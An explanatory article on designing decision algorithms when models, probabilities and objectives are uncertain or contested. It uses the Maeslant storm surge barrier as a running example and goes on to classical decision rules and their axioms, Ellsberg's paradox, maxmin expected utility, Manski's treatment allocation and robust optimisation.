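# Designing decision algorithms when the model of the world and the objective are both uncertain

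## What deep uncertainty is and what a decision algorithm needs

A decision algorithm is a procedure that takes in information and returns an action or a recommendation. Doctors can use one to turn a patient's vital signs into a diagnosis, and aircraft carry collision avoidance systems that choose a manoeuvre. To build one, designers need a model of what each action will cause and an objective, a function that ranks outcomes and that the algorithm maximises or minimises. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The usual definition of the term comes from a 2003 book on long-term public policy by analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

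### The parts of a decision algorithm

The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates each 210 m wide, lies in the canal that connects the port of Rotterdam with the North Sea. The Dutch chose a movable barrier in 1987 because it would keep the port open to ships in ordinary weather. The gates close automatically when the forecast water level exceeds 3 m above mean sea level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 m near Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for waterways and flood protection.

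The options here are to close the gates or leave them open. The model predicts the water level in the city from the weather, using wind and air pressure to simulate the North Sea, then adding the effects of the tide and the Rhine's flow. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) uses a simple approximation for the river's effect, in which every extra 1,000 cubic metres per second of Rhine water raises the level at Rotterdam by about 4 cm. A designer can be wrong about more than the physics, and in Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), the engineer Mykel Kochenderfer lists uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, the present state of the environment, how others will respond and the model itself.

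The objective is to keep the land behind the barrier dry and the port open, but each closure helps with the first and hinders the second. The decision rule uses the model's output and the objective to choose an action. At the barrier, the rule compares the model's output with a threshold, the value at which a system switches from one action to another. People set that threshold at 3 m by weighing flooded streets against delayed ships beforehand, so the rule doesn't weigh them again at each decision.

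They can also change the critical level at which the gates close. For storm Eleanor, Rijkswaterstaat lowered it to 2.6 m, according to the trade site Dutch Water Sector, and the gates closed. No forecast crossed the regular critical level until December 2023, as Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier*, so the gates would have stayed open during Eleanor if the level had not been lowered.

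The same site has a second decision algorithm, whose threshold is a probability. Maintenance crews must stop work when the water at the barrier reaches 1.7 m. A program uses 50 versions of the water level forecast to calculate the chance that the water will pass that mark in the coming days. It reports the work as safe if the chance is at most 1%, a limit that experts chose by judgement. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues tested this limit on 5,802 days of old forecasts and found 1,626 false alarms and one miss. When they raised the limit to 50%, the same forecasts gave 121 false alarms and 287 misses. The limit depends on how much danger to a crew is acceptable, which can't be determined from a forecast.

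Checking the software does not answer that question either. One program at the barrier decides when to close and open, and separate control systems carry out its decisions. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) translates the design of one of those control systems into a mathematical model and tests 40 properties, of which 36 held at once. It also reports a fault in the design document that allows more pumps to run than the electricity budget permits when pumps malfunction. Such work can establish whether software meets its specification, but whether 3 m belongs in the specification is a matter for human oversight, in which people review an algorithm's single decisions or the rules and thresholds it applies. For single decisions, an operational team watches the automatic process whenever flooding threatens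 and can step in.

### Expected utility and its inputs

The standard decision rule in economics and computer science is to maximise expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a few conditions for consistent preferences. One is that a person who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cookies must also prefer apples to cookies. They showed that anyone who meets the conditions acts as if each outcome had a number, its utility, and as if the best option were the one with the highest average. The lecture slides *Making Simple Decisions* give the value of a gamble as the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. For an option *a* the sum is:

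EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a scenario, one complete assumption about how the world is or will turn out. P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that scenario if one takes option *a*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the result. The formula requires a list of options, a list of scenarios, a probability for every scenario, a model of what each option leads to in each scenario, and a utility for every result.

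An example with invented figures shows how much the decision depends on the probabilities and utilities. Suppose a storm has a 2% chance of flooding the city if the gates stay open, and the gates fail once in a hundred closures. A flood reduces utility by 1,000 units, and closing the port reduces it by 5. Leaving the gates open has an expected utility of −0.02 × 1,000 = −20. Closing them has an expected utility of −5 − (0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000) = −5.2, so the algorithm closes the gates.

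If one expert puts the chance of a flood at 0.2%, leaving the gates open scores −2 and closing them scores −5.02, so the algorithm leaves them open. A hydrologist who keeps the original 2% but whose model has the inner dykes hold back most of the water, so that a flood costs 100 units, gets the same two scores. If instead the port values a closure at 30 units and everything else stays as it was, leaving the gates open scores −20 and closing them scores −30.2. A disagreement about the probability, the model or the values can therefore reverse the decision, and the formula provides no way to resolve it.

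Some decision rules don't need probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. Both rules still need the scenarios, the model and a way to value the outcomes.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

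This field builds on an older distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, and later writers call this Knightian uncertainty. A business that knows the odds can treat its losses over many ventures as a fixed cost, as Knight pointed out, but it can't average out losses this way in a one-off decision.

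Knight himself acknowledged that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how someone acts in a single decision, because people tend to turn their opinions into odds and act on them as they would on any other odds. A designer can do the same by asking an expert for a probability and putting it into the formula. This fails when a second expert gives a different probability and there is no record of similar cases to show which is better.

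Storm surges fall in between. Van den Brink and de Goederen wanted to know how often the barrier would have to close twice within a month, since the first closure might damage it. Their measurements went back to 1888 and, after correction for sea level rise and sinking land, contained ten surges above 3 m on the coast, all at least 1.2 years apart. So they ran a surge model on 6,282 years of simulated weather and estimated one double closure in 150 years, with an uncertainty of more than a factor of two. This estimate makes double closure close to a risk in Knight's sense, provided one trusts the model.

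Sea level is harder to assign probabilities to. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimate that closures become twice as frequent with every 18 cm of rise. The sea at the coast near Rotterdam is 60 cm higher by 2101 in a middle climate scenario, and by 2083 in a high one. Which scenario deserves more weight depends partly on future emissions, and researchers disagree on whether anyone should assign probabilities to those emissions. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that many argue scientific knowledge about emissions does not support reliable probabilities. Others reply that if experts decline to give any, non-experts will supply less well-informed ones.

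Deep uncertainty covers this kind of dispute and adds two more. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on:

- the models that describe how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
- the probability distributions for key variables and parameters;
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

Any one of these is sufficient. The DMDU (decision making under deep uncertainty) Society, the field's professional association, also includes disagreement over which consequences to consider, and notes that such decisions often stretch over time. Unlike Knight's distinction, which concerns probabilities, RAND's definition applies even when the parties accept the same probabilities but want different things.

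Marchau and colleagues divide uncertainty into levels. At the first, people expect the near future to resemble the past, as with mail delivery. At the second, they can attach probabilities to possible futures, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At the third, they can name a few plausible futures but not their probabilities, and keeping an umbrella in the car is a sensible response. At the fourth, deep uncertainty, there are either a great many plausible futures or none that anyone can specify. Planners often mistake a higher level for a lower one. Most forecasts of Channel Tunnel passenger traffic left out budget airlines and changes in ferry prices. Traffic was still far below the projections more than twenty years after the tunnel opened, at about 21 million passengers in 2017. Because the models left out these factors, more careful probabilities for the variables they did include would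 not have fixed the forecasts.

RAND concludes from cases like this that "predict-then-act" methods, which forecast first and then choose the best response, make experts overconfident and shut other people out of the discussion. It argues that planners should instead look for policies that hold up across many futures and can be adjusted later. Robust Decision Making, RAND's own method, tests candidate plans in many simulated futures and looks for the conditions in which they fail. RAND has an interest in the argument. Marchau and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop the method, make the narrower claim that such methods take effort, which is worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the options are many and the system is complex. Tonight's decision at the barrier has two options and a forecasting system that people have checked against years of measurements, so predicting and then acting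 seems reasonable. The newer methods are much better suited to deciding how to protect Rotterdam over the next eighty years.

### Unknown and contested objectives

RAND's third item, the value of outcomes, combines two problems that need different remedies. An objective can be unknown, meaning that more information would settle it, or contested, meaning that people want different things and would still want them if they knew all the facts.

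Nobody knows what an hour of closure costs the shipping companies until someone goes through the port's accounts. People also disagree about whether those living behind the dykes should accept a slightly higher chance of flooding so that ships lose fewer hours, and going through the accounts will not settle that. The conflict is likely to get worse. In EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), a Dutch news report, the flood safety adviser Harold van Waveren warned that a rising sea will force the barrier to close more often, and ships cannot enter or leave the port while it is closed.

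People may also be unsure what they want. Knight observed that a producer has to estimate future demand as well as the results of production, because the consumer "does not know what he will want, and how much, and how badly". An algorithm can reduce this ignorance by asking people or watching what they choose. When the objective is contested, asking only measures the disagreement more precisely. Someone then has to decide whose valuation counts and for how much, and averaging everyone's answers is already one such decision. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, proposes that experts work through such choices with decision makers and the public, using several models side by side.

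Real disputes often involve uncertainty about both the model and the objective, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell the two apart. Two people who argue over the 3 m line may disagree about how much damage a flood does, or about how much the port matters. One practical test is to give both people the same facts and see what they still disagree about. The result may not last, because new stakeholders arrive and preferences change.

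### Decisions in sequence

Most decision algorithms act more than once, and an early action changes what is possible later. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has sets of states *s* and actions *a*, transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function R(*s*, *a*) that scores each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, and the best policy maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *t* counts the steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the barrier, a state could combine the forecast with the condition of the gates. Closing the gates protects the city tonight but carries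 a small probability of a transition to "damaged", which would be dangerous if a second storm came within the month. In an MDP, uncertainty about the model is uncertainty about the transition probabilities, and uncertainty about the objective is uncertainty about the reward function.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on decision algorithms under deep uncertainty draws on six kinds of evidence, which answer different questions.

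| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theorems | What follows for a decision rule if certain assumptions hold? |
| Simulations | In which modelled futures does a plan succeed or fail? |
| Training experiments | What does a system learn to do when its reward differs from what its designers want? |
| Deployed systems | What happened, and to whom, when an organisation put a method to use? |
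| Experiments with people | Do people who review an algorithm's output catch its mistakes? |
| Inquiries, court cases and laws | Who chose the objective, and who has to answer for the harm? |

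## What theorems show about choosing without probabilities

In the early 1950s, economists and mathematicians worked out several rules for choosing an option when nobody can attach probabilities to the scenarios. They also proposed axioms, which are conditions a sensible rule should meet, and proved which rules satisfy which axioms. Their theorems assume that the list of scenarios is complete and that everyone accepts the utility of each option in each scenario. The theorems therefore cover only one part of deep uncertainty, the disagreement about probabilities.

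### The four classical rules

The first step is to discard dominated options, and few people dispute it. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. This rarely settles the matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls situations with a single best choice "rare and uninteresting". Four classical rules choose among the options that remain:

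- Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, compares options by their worst utility.
- Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares them by their largest regret. In symbols, the regret of option *a* in scenario *s* is max over *b* of U(*b*, *s*), minus U(*a*, *s*).
- Hurwicz's rule, also from 1951, scores each option as α × (worst utility) + (1 − α) × (best utility) and picks the highest score. The user sets α between 0 and 1, and at α = 1 the rule becomes maximin.
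- Laplace's rule treats all scenarios as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average.

Suppose a coastal town has three plans for dealing with floods. The sea rises fast in the first scenario, slowly in the second and not at all in the third. The plans' utilities are invented.

| Plan | Fast rise | Slow rise | No rise | Worst | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
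| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7.3 |
| C | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 8.7 |

Maximin picks A, minimax regret picks B and Laplace's rule picks C. Plan A's largest regret is 5 because, if the sea does not rise fast, the town gets 8 when it could have had 13. Hurwicz's rule picks A when α is above 5/13, or about 0.38, and C when α is below that, but it never picks B.

### Sensitivity to the lists of options and scenarios

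Now suppose the engineers discover that C is impossible to build. The payoffs of A and B stay the same, but the best achievable result in the last two scenarios falls from 13 to 9. A's largest regret drops to 1 while B's stays at 4, so minimax regret switches from B to A, even though the town was not going to build C anyway. Economists call this menu dependence, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that it is very widespread when planners use minimax regret.

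Menu dependence lets whoever draws up the list of options influence the choice. A contractor who wants to build B has a reason to keep C under discussion, even though C will never win. Electricity planners, who call the rule least worst regret, face the same problem when they decide which projects to compare.

The statistician Herman Chernoff considered menu dependence a serious defect in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) objects that he never explained why a reasonable rule must avoid it, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that obeying an axiom against menu dependence is not in itself a sound basis for judging a rule. It also notes that when doctors choose a treatment after a randomised trial, maximin ignores the trial data, while minimax regret uses them. This seems a strong point in favour of minimax regret for any system meant to learn. Chernoff's objection is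 stronger where someone with an interest in the outcome can add options, and weaker where circumstances fix the list, as with closing a storm barrier or leaving it open.

Laplace's rule depends on the list of scenarios instead. Suppose a modeller splits "fast rise" into fast rise with heavy storms and fast rise with ordinary storms, with the same payoffs in both, making four scenarios. A still averages 8, but B and C now average 6.5, so the rule picks A instead of C. Each plan also pays the same in the last two original scenarios, so the modeller could have merged those instead, and A would again win. Robust satisficing, which looks for plans that do acceptably well in many scenarios, has a similar weakness if it just counts scenarios.

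### Milnor's axioms

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a RAND research memorandum, systematically compared such rules using ten axioms. All four rules meet six of them. The rules rank all the options without going in circles (ordering), and they ignore the labels of options and scenarios (symmetry). They rank one option above another if it is better in every scenario (strong domination). Their rankings do not reverse abruptly as payoffs change smoothly (continuity), and do not depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale (linearity). Adding an option does not change the ranking of the old ones if there is no scenario in which the new option beats all the old ones. The rules differ on the other four axioms.

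| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz (α below 1) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding any option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every option in one scenario leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication: listing a scenario twice leaves the ranking unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
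| Convexity: if two options tie, an even mixture of them is at least as good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Maximin violates column linearity. Suppose an insurer promises the town 10 units if there is a fast rise, whatever the town builds. The worst payoffs become 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so maximin switches from A to C. Critics find this odd because the payment does not depend on the town's choice. A defender of maximin can reply that a fast rise is no longer a disaster once the insurer pays, so the town can accept the risk. That reply is weaker if the utilities already reflect how bad a disaster is.

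Hurwicz's rule fails convexity because it gives weight to the best case. With three scenarios, a bet that pays 1 only in the first and a bet that pays 1 only in the second each score 1 − α. An equal mixture of the two bets pays at most 0.5, so it scores half as much.

No rule can meet all ten axioms. If two options pay (6, 1) and (3, 4) in two scenarios, symmetry and row adjunction require a rule to treat (6, 1) as equal to (1, 6). Column linearity lets us subtract 1 from both options in the first scenario and 4 in the second without changing their ranking, which turns (1, 6) and (3, 4) into (0, 2) and (2, 0). These differ only in the order of the scenarios, so they tie, and so do the original options. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals, and strong domination then ranks the option with the larger total first. These axioms therefore force a rule to rank options by their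 total payoff, as Laplace's rule does, and that violates column duplication.

*Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates this result and the matching results for other rules. For example, maximin is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, continuity, row adjunction, column duplication and convexity.

Giving up column linearity may look like an easy way out, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that a conflict remains without it. The proof uses three options:

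- *x* pays (2, 1, 1);
- *y* pays (1, 2, 2);
- *z* pays (2, 2, 1).

The last two scenarios are duplicates for *x* and *y*. Merging them leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie by symmetry. *y* and *z* contain the same payoffs in a different order, so they tie too. *x* therefore ties with *z*, although *z* is never worse and is better in the second scenario. A rule that never ties an option with one that dominates it must give up at least one of symmetry, transitivity, row adjunction and column duplication. Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to Laplace's rule, that it depends on how someone divides up the scenarios, applies to every plausible rival too. The dependence may still do harm, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer a rival.

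### What later characterisations changed

Maximin avoids Gustafsson's conflict only by ranking *x* and *z* as equal, since both have a worst payoff of 1. Lexicographic maximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. It prefers *z*, but unlike maximin, it violates column duplication.

Maskin derived the repaired rule differently, by asking what happens if people can only rank outcomes. Earlier theorems measured outcomes with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which come from preferences between gambles with known probabilities. Maskin thought it a bit odd to rely on them in a theory that rejects probabilities. With rankings alone, averages and regrets have no meaning, because there are no differences to add or compare. Only lexicographic maximin and its optimistic mirror image satisfy a few further axioms, and a mild requirement of pessimism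 rules out the second. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on how precisely people can state their objective.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* sets out a theorem from the early 1950s in which four axioms that seem weak, including symmetry and a form of column duplication, leave only rules that depend on nothing but each option's best and worst payoffs. An option that yields 1 in 99 scenarios out of 100 then ties with one that yields 1 in a single scenario, if both yield 0 elsewhere. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats similar axioms as convincing grounds for rejecting both Laplace's rule and minimax regret, but the tie could equally be a reason to doubt the axioms. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the 99 scenarios are separate ways for things to go well or one way described in great detail.

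Stoye (2011) put the main rules into one framework and found that the independence axiom selects minimax regret over maximin. This axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose the town must choose between A and C, but a coin toss decides whether its choice counts. If the choice does not count, the government imposes a plan that pays 16, 0 and 0. Before the toss, A has average payoffs of 12, 4 and 4, and C has 8, 6.5 and 6.5. Maximin now picks C, although it would pick A if the choice were certain to count. Minimax regret picks A in both cases. Someone who finds maximin's switch unreasonable has an argument for minimax regret that Chernoff's objection does not rebut. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats menu dependence as a behavioural sign that the chooser perceives the probabilities as unclear.

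Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, point out that Milnor assumed the same payoffs are possible in every scenario. Suppose instead that a firm's best result in a recession is below its worst result in a boom. The symmetry axiom then cannot be applied to the two scenarios, and a rule that ignores the recession altogether satisfies Milnor's axioms for maximin. If the payoff ranges overlap, the standard characterisations hold again, with some changes to the axioms.

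In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz studied artificial agents whose utilities an observer does not know. They proved that a policy fits maximin under some assignment of utilities exactly when it fits minimax regret under some assignment. An auditor who sees only what the agent does in each state of information therefore can't tell which of the two rules it follows, so the designer has to disclose the rule or the utilities.

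### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

The classical rules either use no information about probabilities or, in Laplace's case, assume without evidence that all states are equally likely. People often have partial information. For example, Daniel Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Gamble I pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red, and Gamble II pays $100 if it is black. Gamble III pays $100 for red or yellow, and Gamble IV pays $100 for black or yellow.

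According to Ellsberg's *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices if people simply want the better chance of winning. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in both bets. According to the abstract, none of maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule produces this pattern.

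In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does, maxmin expected utility. It uses a set *P* of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest:

V(*a*) = min over *p* in *P* of Σₛ *p*(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

For the urn, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected winnings are $33 for gamble I and $0 for II, so the rule picks I. They are $33 for III and $67 for IV, so it picks IV. The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains a single distribution, and maximin if it contains every possible distribution (Lim and Park, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, 2026). Unlike minimax regret, the rule keeps its ranking when someone adds or removes options, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes.

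Experts can use the rule without agreeing on a probability. Suppose several hydrologists give the town different probabilities of a fast rise, and the set runs from the lowest to the highest. C's lowest expected utility is 13 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the highest probability any of them gives. The rule picks C if *p* is below 5/13 and A if it is above. The choice therefore depends only on the most pessimistic hydrologist's estimate, so the town needs a way to determine who counts as an expert.

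### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a coherent agent should still settle on one probability for each scenario. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain axioms acts as if they maximised expected utility with a single probability distribution. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore any scenario in which two options pay the same. Gambles I and II both pay nothing for yellow, and III and IV both pay $100 for it. If we ignore yellow, III is the same bet as I and IV is the same as II, so anyone who prefers I should also prefer III. Bayesians therefore think Ellsberg's subjects made a mistake they should correct.

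A second argument concerns plans that depend on future data. Lim and Park show that a Bayesian who makes such a plan will still want to follow it after seeing the data, while someone who considers the worst case over a set of probabilities may want to abandon it. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, add that updating each distribution in the set separately can prevent an agent from learning properly. They propose weighting the distributions.

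Critics of the Bayesian view usually reply that Savage's theorem does not determine which probability to adopt. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online heart disease risk calculators and got results ranging from 25% to 53%. An insurance buyer could adopt either figure and satisfy every axiom, but the two could lead to different decisions. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that it is not especially rational to base an important decision on an arbitrarily chosen probability, and that it would be better to admit that one doesn't know. Gilboa is not a neutral judge here because he helped devise the rival rule.

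Using a single probability makes an algorithm consistent and easier to compute, but it can hide a disagreement that the people affected would want to know about. Using a set of probabilities keeps the disagreement visible but makes the algorithm somewhat less consistent over time, and someone still has to choose the set.

### Dividing a population between two treatments

Each rule so far picks one option for everyone. The economist Charles Manski asked what happens when a planner can give different treatments to different members of a large group of people whose recorded characteristics are the same. Suppose evidence shows only that the average outcome is between 0.4 and 0.6 under treatment A and between 0.2 and 0.9 under treatment B. Giving everyone A could lower the average outcome by up to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 compared with B. Giving everyone B could lower it by up to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 compared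 with A.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the share of people who should get B under minimax regret. With L for the lower bound and U for the upper, it is:

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)] = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 5/9

If B turns out to be better by 0.5, the 4/9 of people given A each lose 0.5, so the average loss across everyone is 0.5 × 4/9, or about 0.22. If A turns out to be better by 0.4, the 5/9 given B each lose 0.4, and the average loss is again about 0.22. Any other split makes one of these average losses larger. Maximin would give everyone A, because A's worst-case value of 0.4 is higher than B's of 0.2. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that maximizing expected utility would also normally give everyone the same treatment, because any split averages the better option with the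 worse one.

The formula assumes that the worst result for one treatment can occur together with the best for the other, and that a planner may add up gains and losses across people. It also gives different treatments to patients with identical records, which some will consider unfair. Manski defends splitting patients between the treatments as a way to avoid giving everyone the worse one.

Splitting also changes the town's problem if it can build A in some districts and C in others. If the payoffs added across districts, an even split would pay 4, 10.5 and 10.5 in the three scenarios, which is as good as B in the first and better in the other two. Minimax regret would put C in 5/13 of the districts and A in the rest, with a largest regret of about 3.1, compared with 4 for B. The rule chose B only because the town had to build one plan everywhere.

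### Choosing which axiom to give up

The theorems prove that at least one axiom must be dropped, but not which one. According to Lim and Park, Stoye advises choosing the rule whose implied behaviour seems most intuitive. Intuitions differ, as the dispute between Chernoff and Sen illustrates. Manski gives axioms less weight because he sees such theorems as interpretations of choices rather than prescriptions. He prefers to judge rules by the consequences of using them.

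A designer can narrow the choice of rule by asking which parts of the problem are arbitrary. If engineers have good reasons for their list of options, menu dependence does little harm and minimax regret is a reasonable candidate. If the scenarios correspond to distinct physical causes that nobody would sensibly split or merge, Laplace's rule is easier to defend. A town that trusts neither its list of options nor its list of scenarios could use maximin or Hurwicz's rule, but it would have to accept that an insurance payment could change which plan it chooses, even if it would receive the payment under every plan.

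## What robust optimisation guarantees and what the guarantee costs

Maximin is easy to apply when a town has three flood plans and three scenarios. But a refinery or an electricity company may have to set a thousand quantities, and each number in its model could take any value within some range. Robust optimisation extends maximin to problems of this size. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains the models, parameters or objectives the solution must handle, and a solver finds the solution with the best worst-case performance over that set. This requires no probabilities, but the designer's choice of set determines what the guarantee covers and how much performance the designer gives up for it.

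### The robust problem

Many planning problems are linear programs. The planner chooses quantities *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each with a cost *c*ⱼ, and has to respect constraints such as limits on fuel or labour, which take the form *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *b*. If *a*·*x* stands for that sum, the robust version is:

minimise *c*·*x* subject to *a*·*x* ≤ *b* for every (*a*, *b*) in *U*

Here *U* is the uncertainty set, and a problem with several constraints has one such line for each. If the costs *c* are also uncertain, the planner minimises a number *t* subject to *c*·*x* ≤ *t* for every *c* in the set, which makes *t* an upper bound on the plan's cost.

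*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2021) bases this formulation on three assumptions. The planner must fix every quantity before the true data appear. The constraints must hold for all data in the set. The planner is not responsible for the result if the data fall outside the set. A factory that can adjust its output later in the year needs less protection than the first assumption implies. The last assumption is hard to accept for a flood defence, because a storm outside the set can still drown people. For such cases, the book offers a variant in which data outside the set may cause the solution to violate a constraint, but by at most a fixed multiple of the data's distance from the set.

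### Small errors in standard test problems

NETLIB is a library of linear programs that programmers use to test their software. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined how small data errors affect the optimal solutions of 90 of these problems. They treated simple numbers such as 1 or 3/4 as exact and left equality constraints unchanged. The remaining coefficients, such as −8.598819, probably came from measurements or forecasts, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed them at random by up to 0.01%.

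In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's right-hand side. In six of those, the violation exceeded 100%, and in one, PILOT4, it was 210,000%.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how such small errors can matter so much. In the optimal solution that Ben-Tal and colleagues print, one term of this constraint adds about 104,958 and the others together subtract about 104,935, leaving 23.4, exactly the required minimum. If the subtracted terms are 0.1% larger, the total falls by about 105, or 4.5 times that minimum. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution breaks the constraint half the time, and in 18% of trials it falls short by more than 150% of the required minimum. Optimisers tend to produce fragile solutions like this because using up slack in a constraint usually saves money.

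Robust solutions removed the problem, and protecting against errors of 0.1% made the objective less than 1% worse in every NETLIB test case. Even that overstates the loss, because the original solution achieves its better value only if the data are exact. However, the result concerns small errors around trusted measurements, so a planner can't use it to estimate how much protection would worsen the objective when experts disagree about whether the sea will rise by 30 cm or by 2 m.

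### How duality makes the problem finite

A constraint that must hold for every member of a continuous set amounts to infinitely many constraints. A solver cannot check them one by one, but it only needs to check the worst case. Suppose the constraint is *a*·*x* ≤ *b*, where *b* is known and the uncertain coefficients *a* satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, *Da* ≤ *d*. For a given *x*, the robust constraint holds if the maximum of *a*·*x* over all such *a* is at most *b*. The difficulty is that this maximum depends on *x*.

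Duality gets around this by turning the maximum into a minimum. Take any list of non-negative weights *y*, one for each inequality, such that *D*ᵀ*y* = *x*. Then for every *a* in the set:

*a*·*x* = *a*·(*D*ᵀ*y*) = (*Da*)·*y* ≤ *d*·*y*

So *d*·*y* is an upper limit on the worst case. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that, for a bounded set, the lowest such limit equals the worst case exactly. The planner can therefore replace the infinitely many constraints with three conditions:

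*d*·*y* ≤ *b*,  *D*ᵀ*y* = *x*,  *y* ≥ 0

The solver now chooses *x* and *y* together, and a single *y* that meets the conditions proves that *x* is safe for the whole set. The result is an ordinary linear program with a few more variables.

*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives the general theorem for linear programs. If the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, for example, the robust problem becomes a conic quadratic program, a slightly harder type that solvers also handle efficiently. With quadratic constraints, however, even a box can make the robust problem NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. Planners then have to use approximations that err on the side of caution. For a box, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's approximation accepts every solution that could withstand errors π/2 (about 1.57) times as large as the planner specified.

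Linearity also helps when experts disagree. If a plan satisfies a linear constraint under each of two experts' coefficients, it also satisfies the constraint under any weighted average of them. A planner can therefore include both models in the uncertainty set without deciding how much weight to give each expert.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose each coefficient lies within δⱼ of its estimate. The robust constraint then amounts to the original one plus a safety reserve, whose size depends on the shape of the set. Allen Soyster proposed the box in 1973. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues, introduced ellipsoids in the late 1990s, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim followed with budgeted sets in 2004. For quantities that can't be negative, the reserves are:

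| Shape | What the set allows | Reserve | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every coefficient is at its worst value at once | Σ δⱼ*x*ⱼ | Linear |
| Ellipsoid of size Ω | The squares of the deviations, each as a share of δⱼ, add up to at most Ω² | Ω × √(Σ δⱼ²*x*ⱼ²) | Conic quadratic |
| Budget Γ | The deviations, each as a share of δⱼ, add up to at most Γ, and none exceeds 1 | Sum of the Γ largest δⱼ*x*ⱼ | Linear |

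Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared boxes with ellipsoids by designing an antenna made of 40 rings. The signal had to be between 0.9 and 1 in a narrow band of directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. The ordinary optimal design leaked 0.018 in the unwanted directions. When they simulated 100 antennas with ring settings off by up to 0.1%, the leakage ranged from 97 to 536, far stronger than the intended signal.

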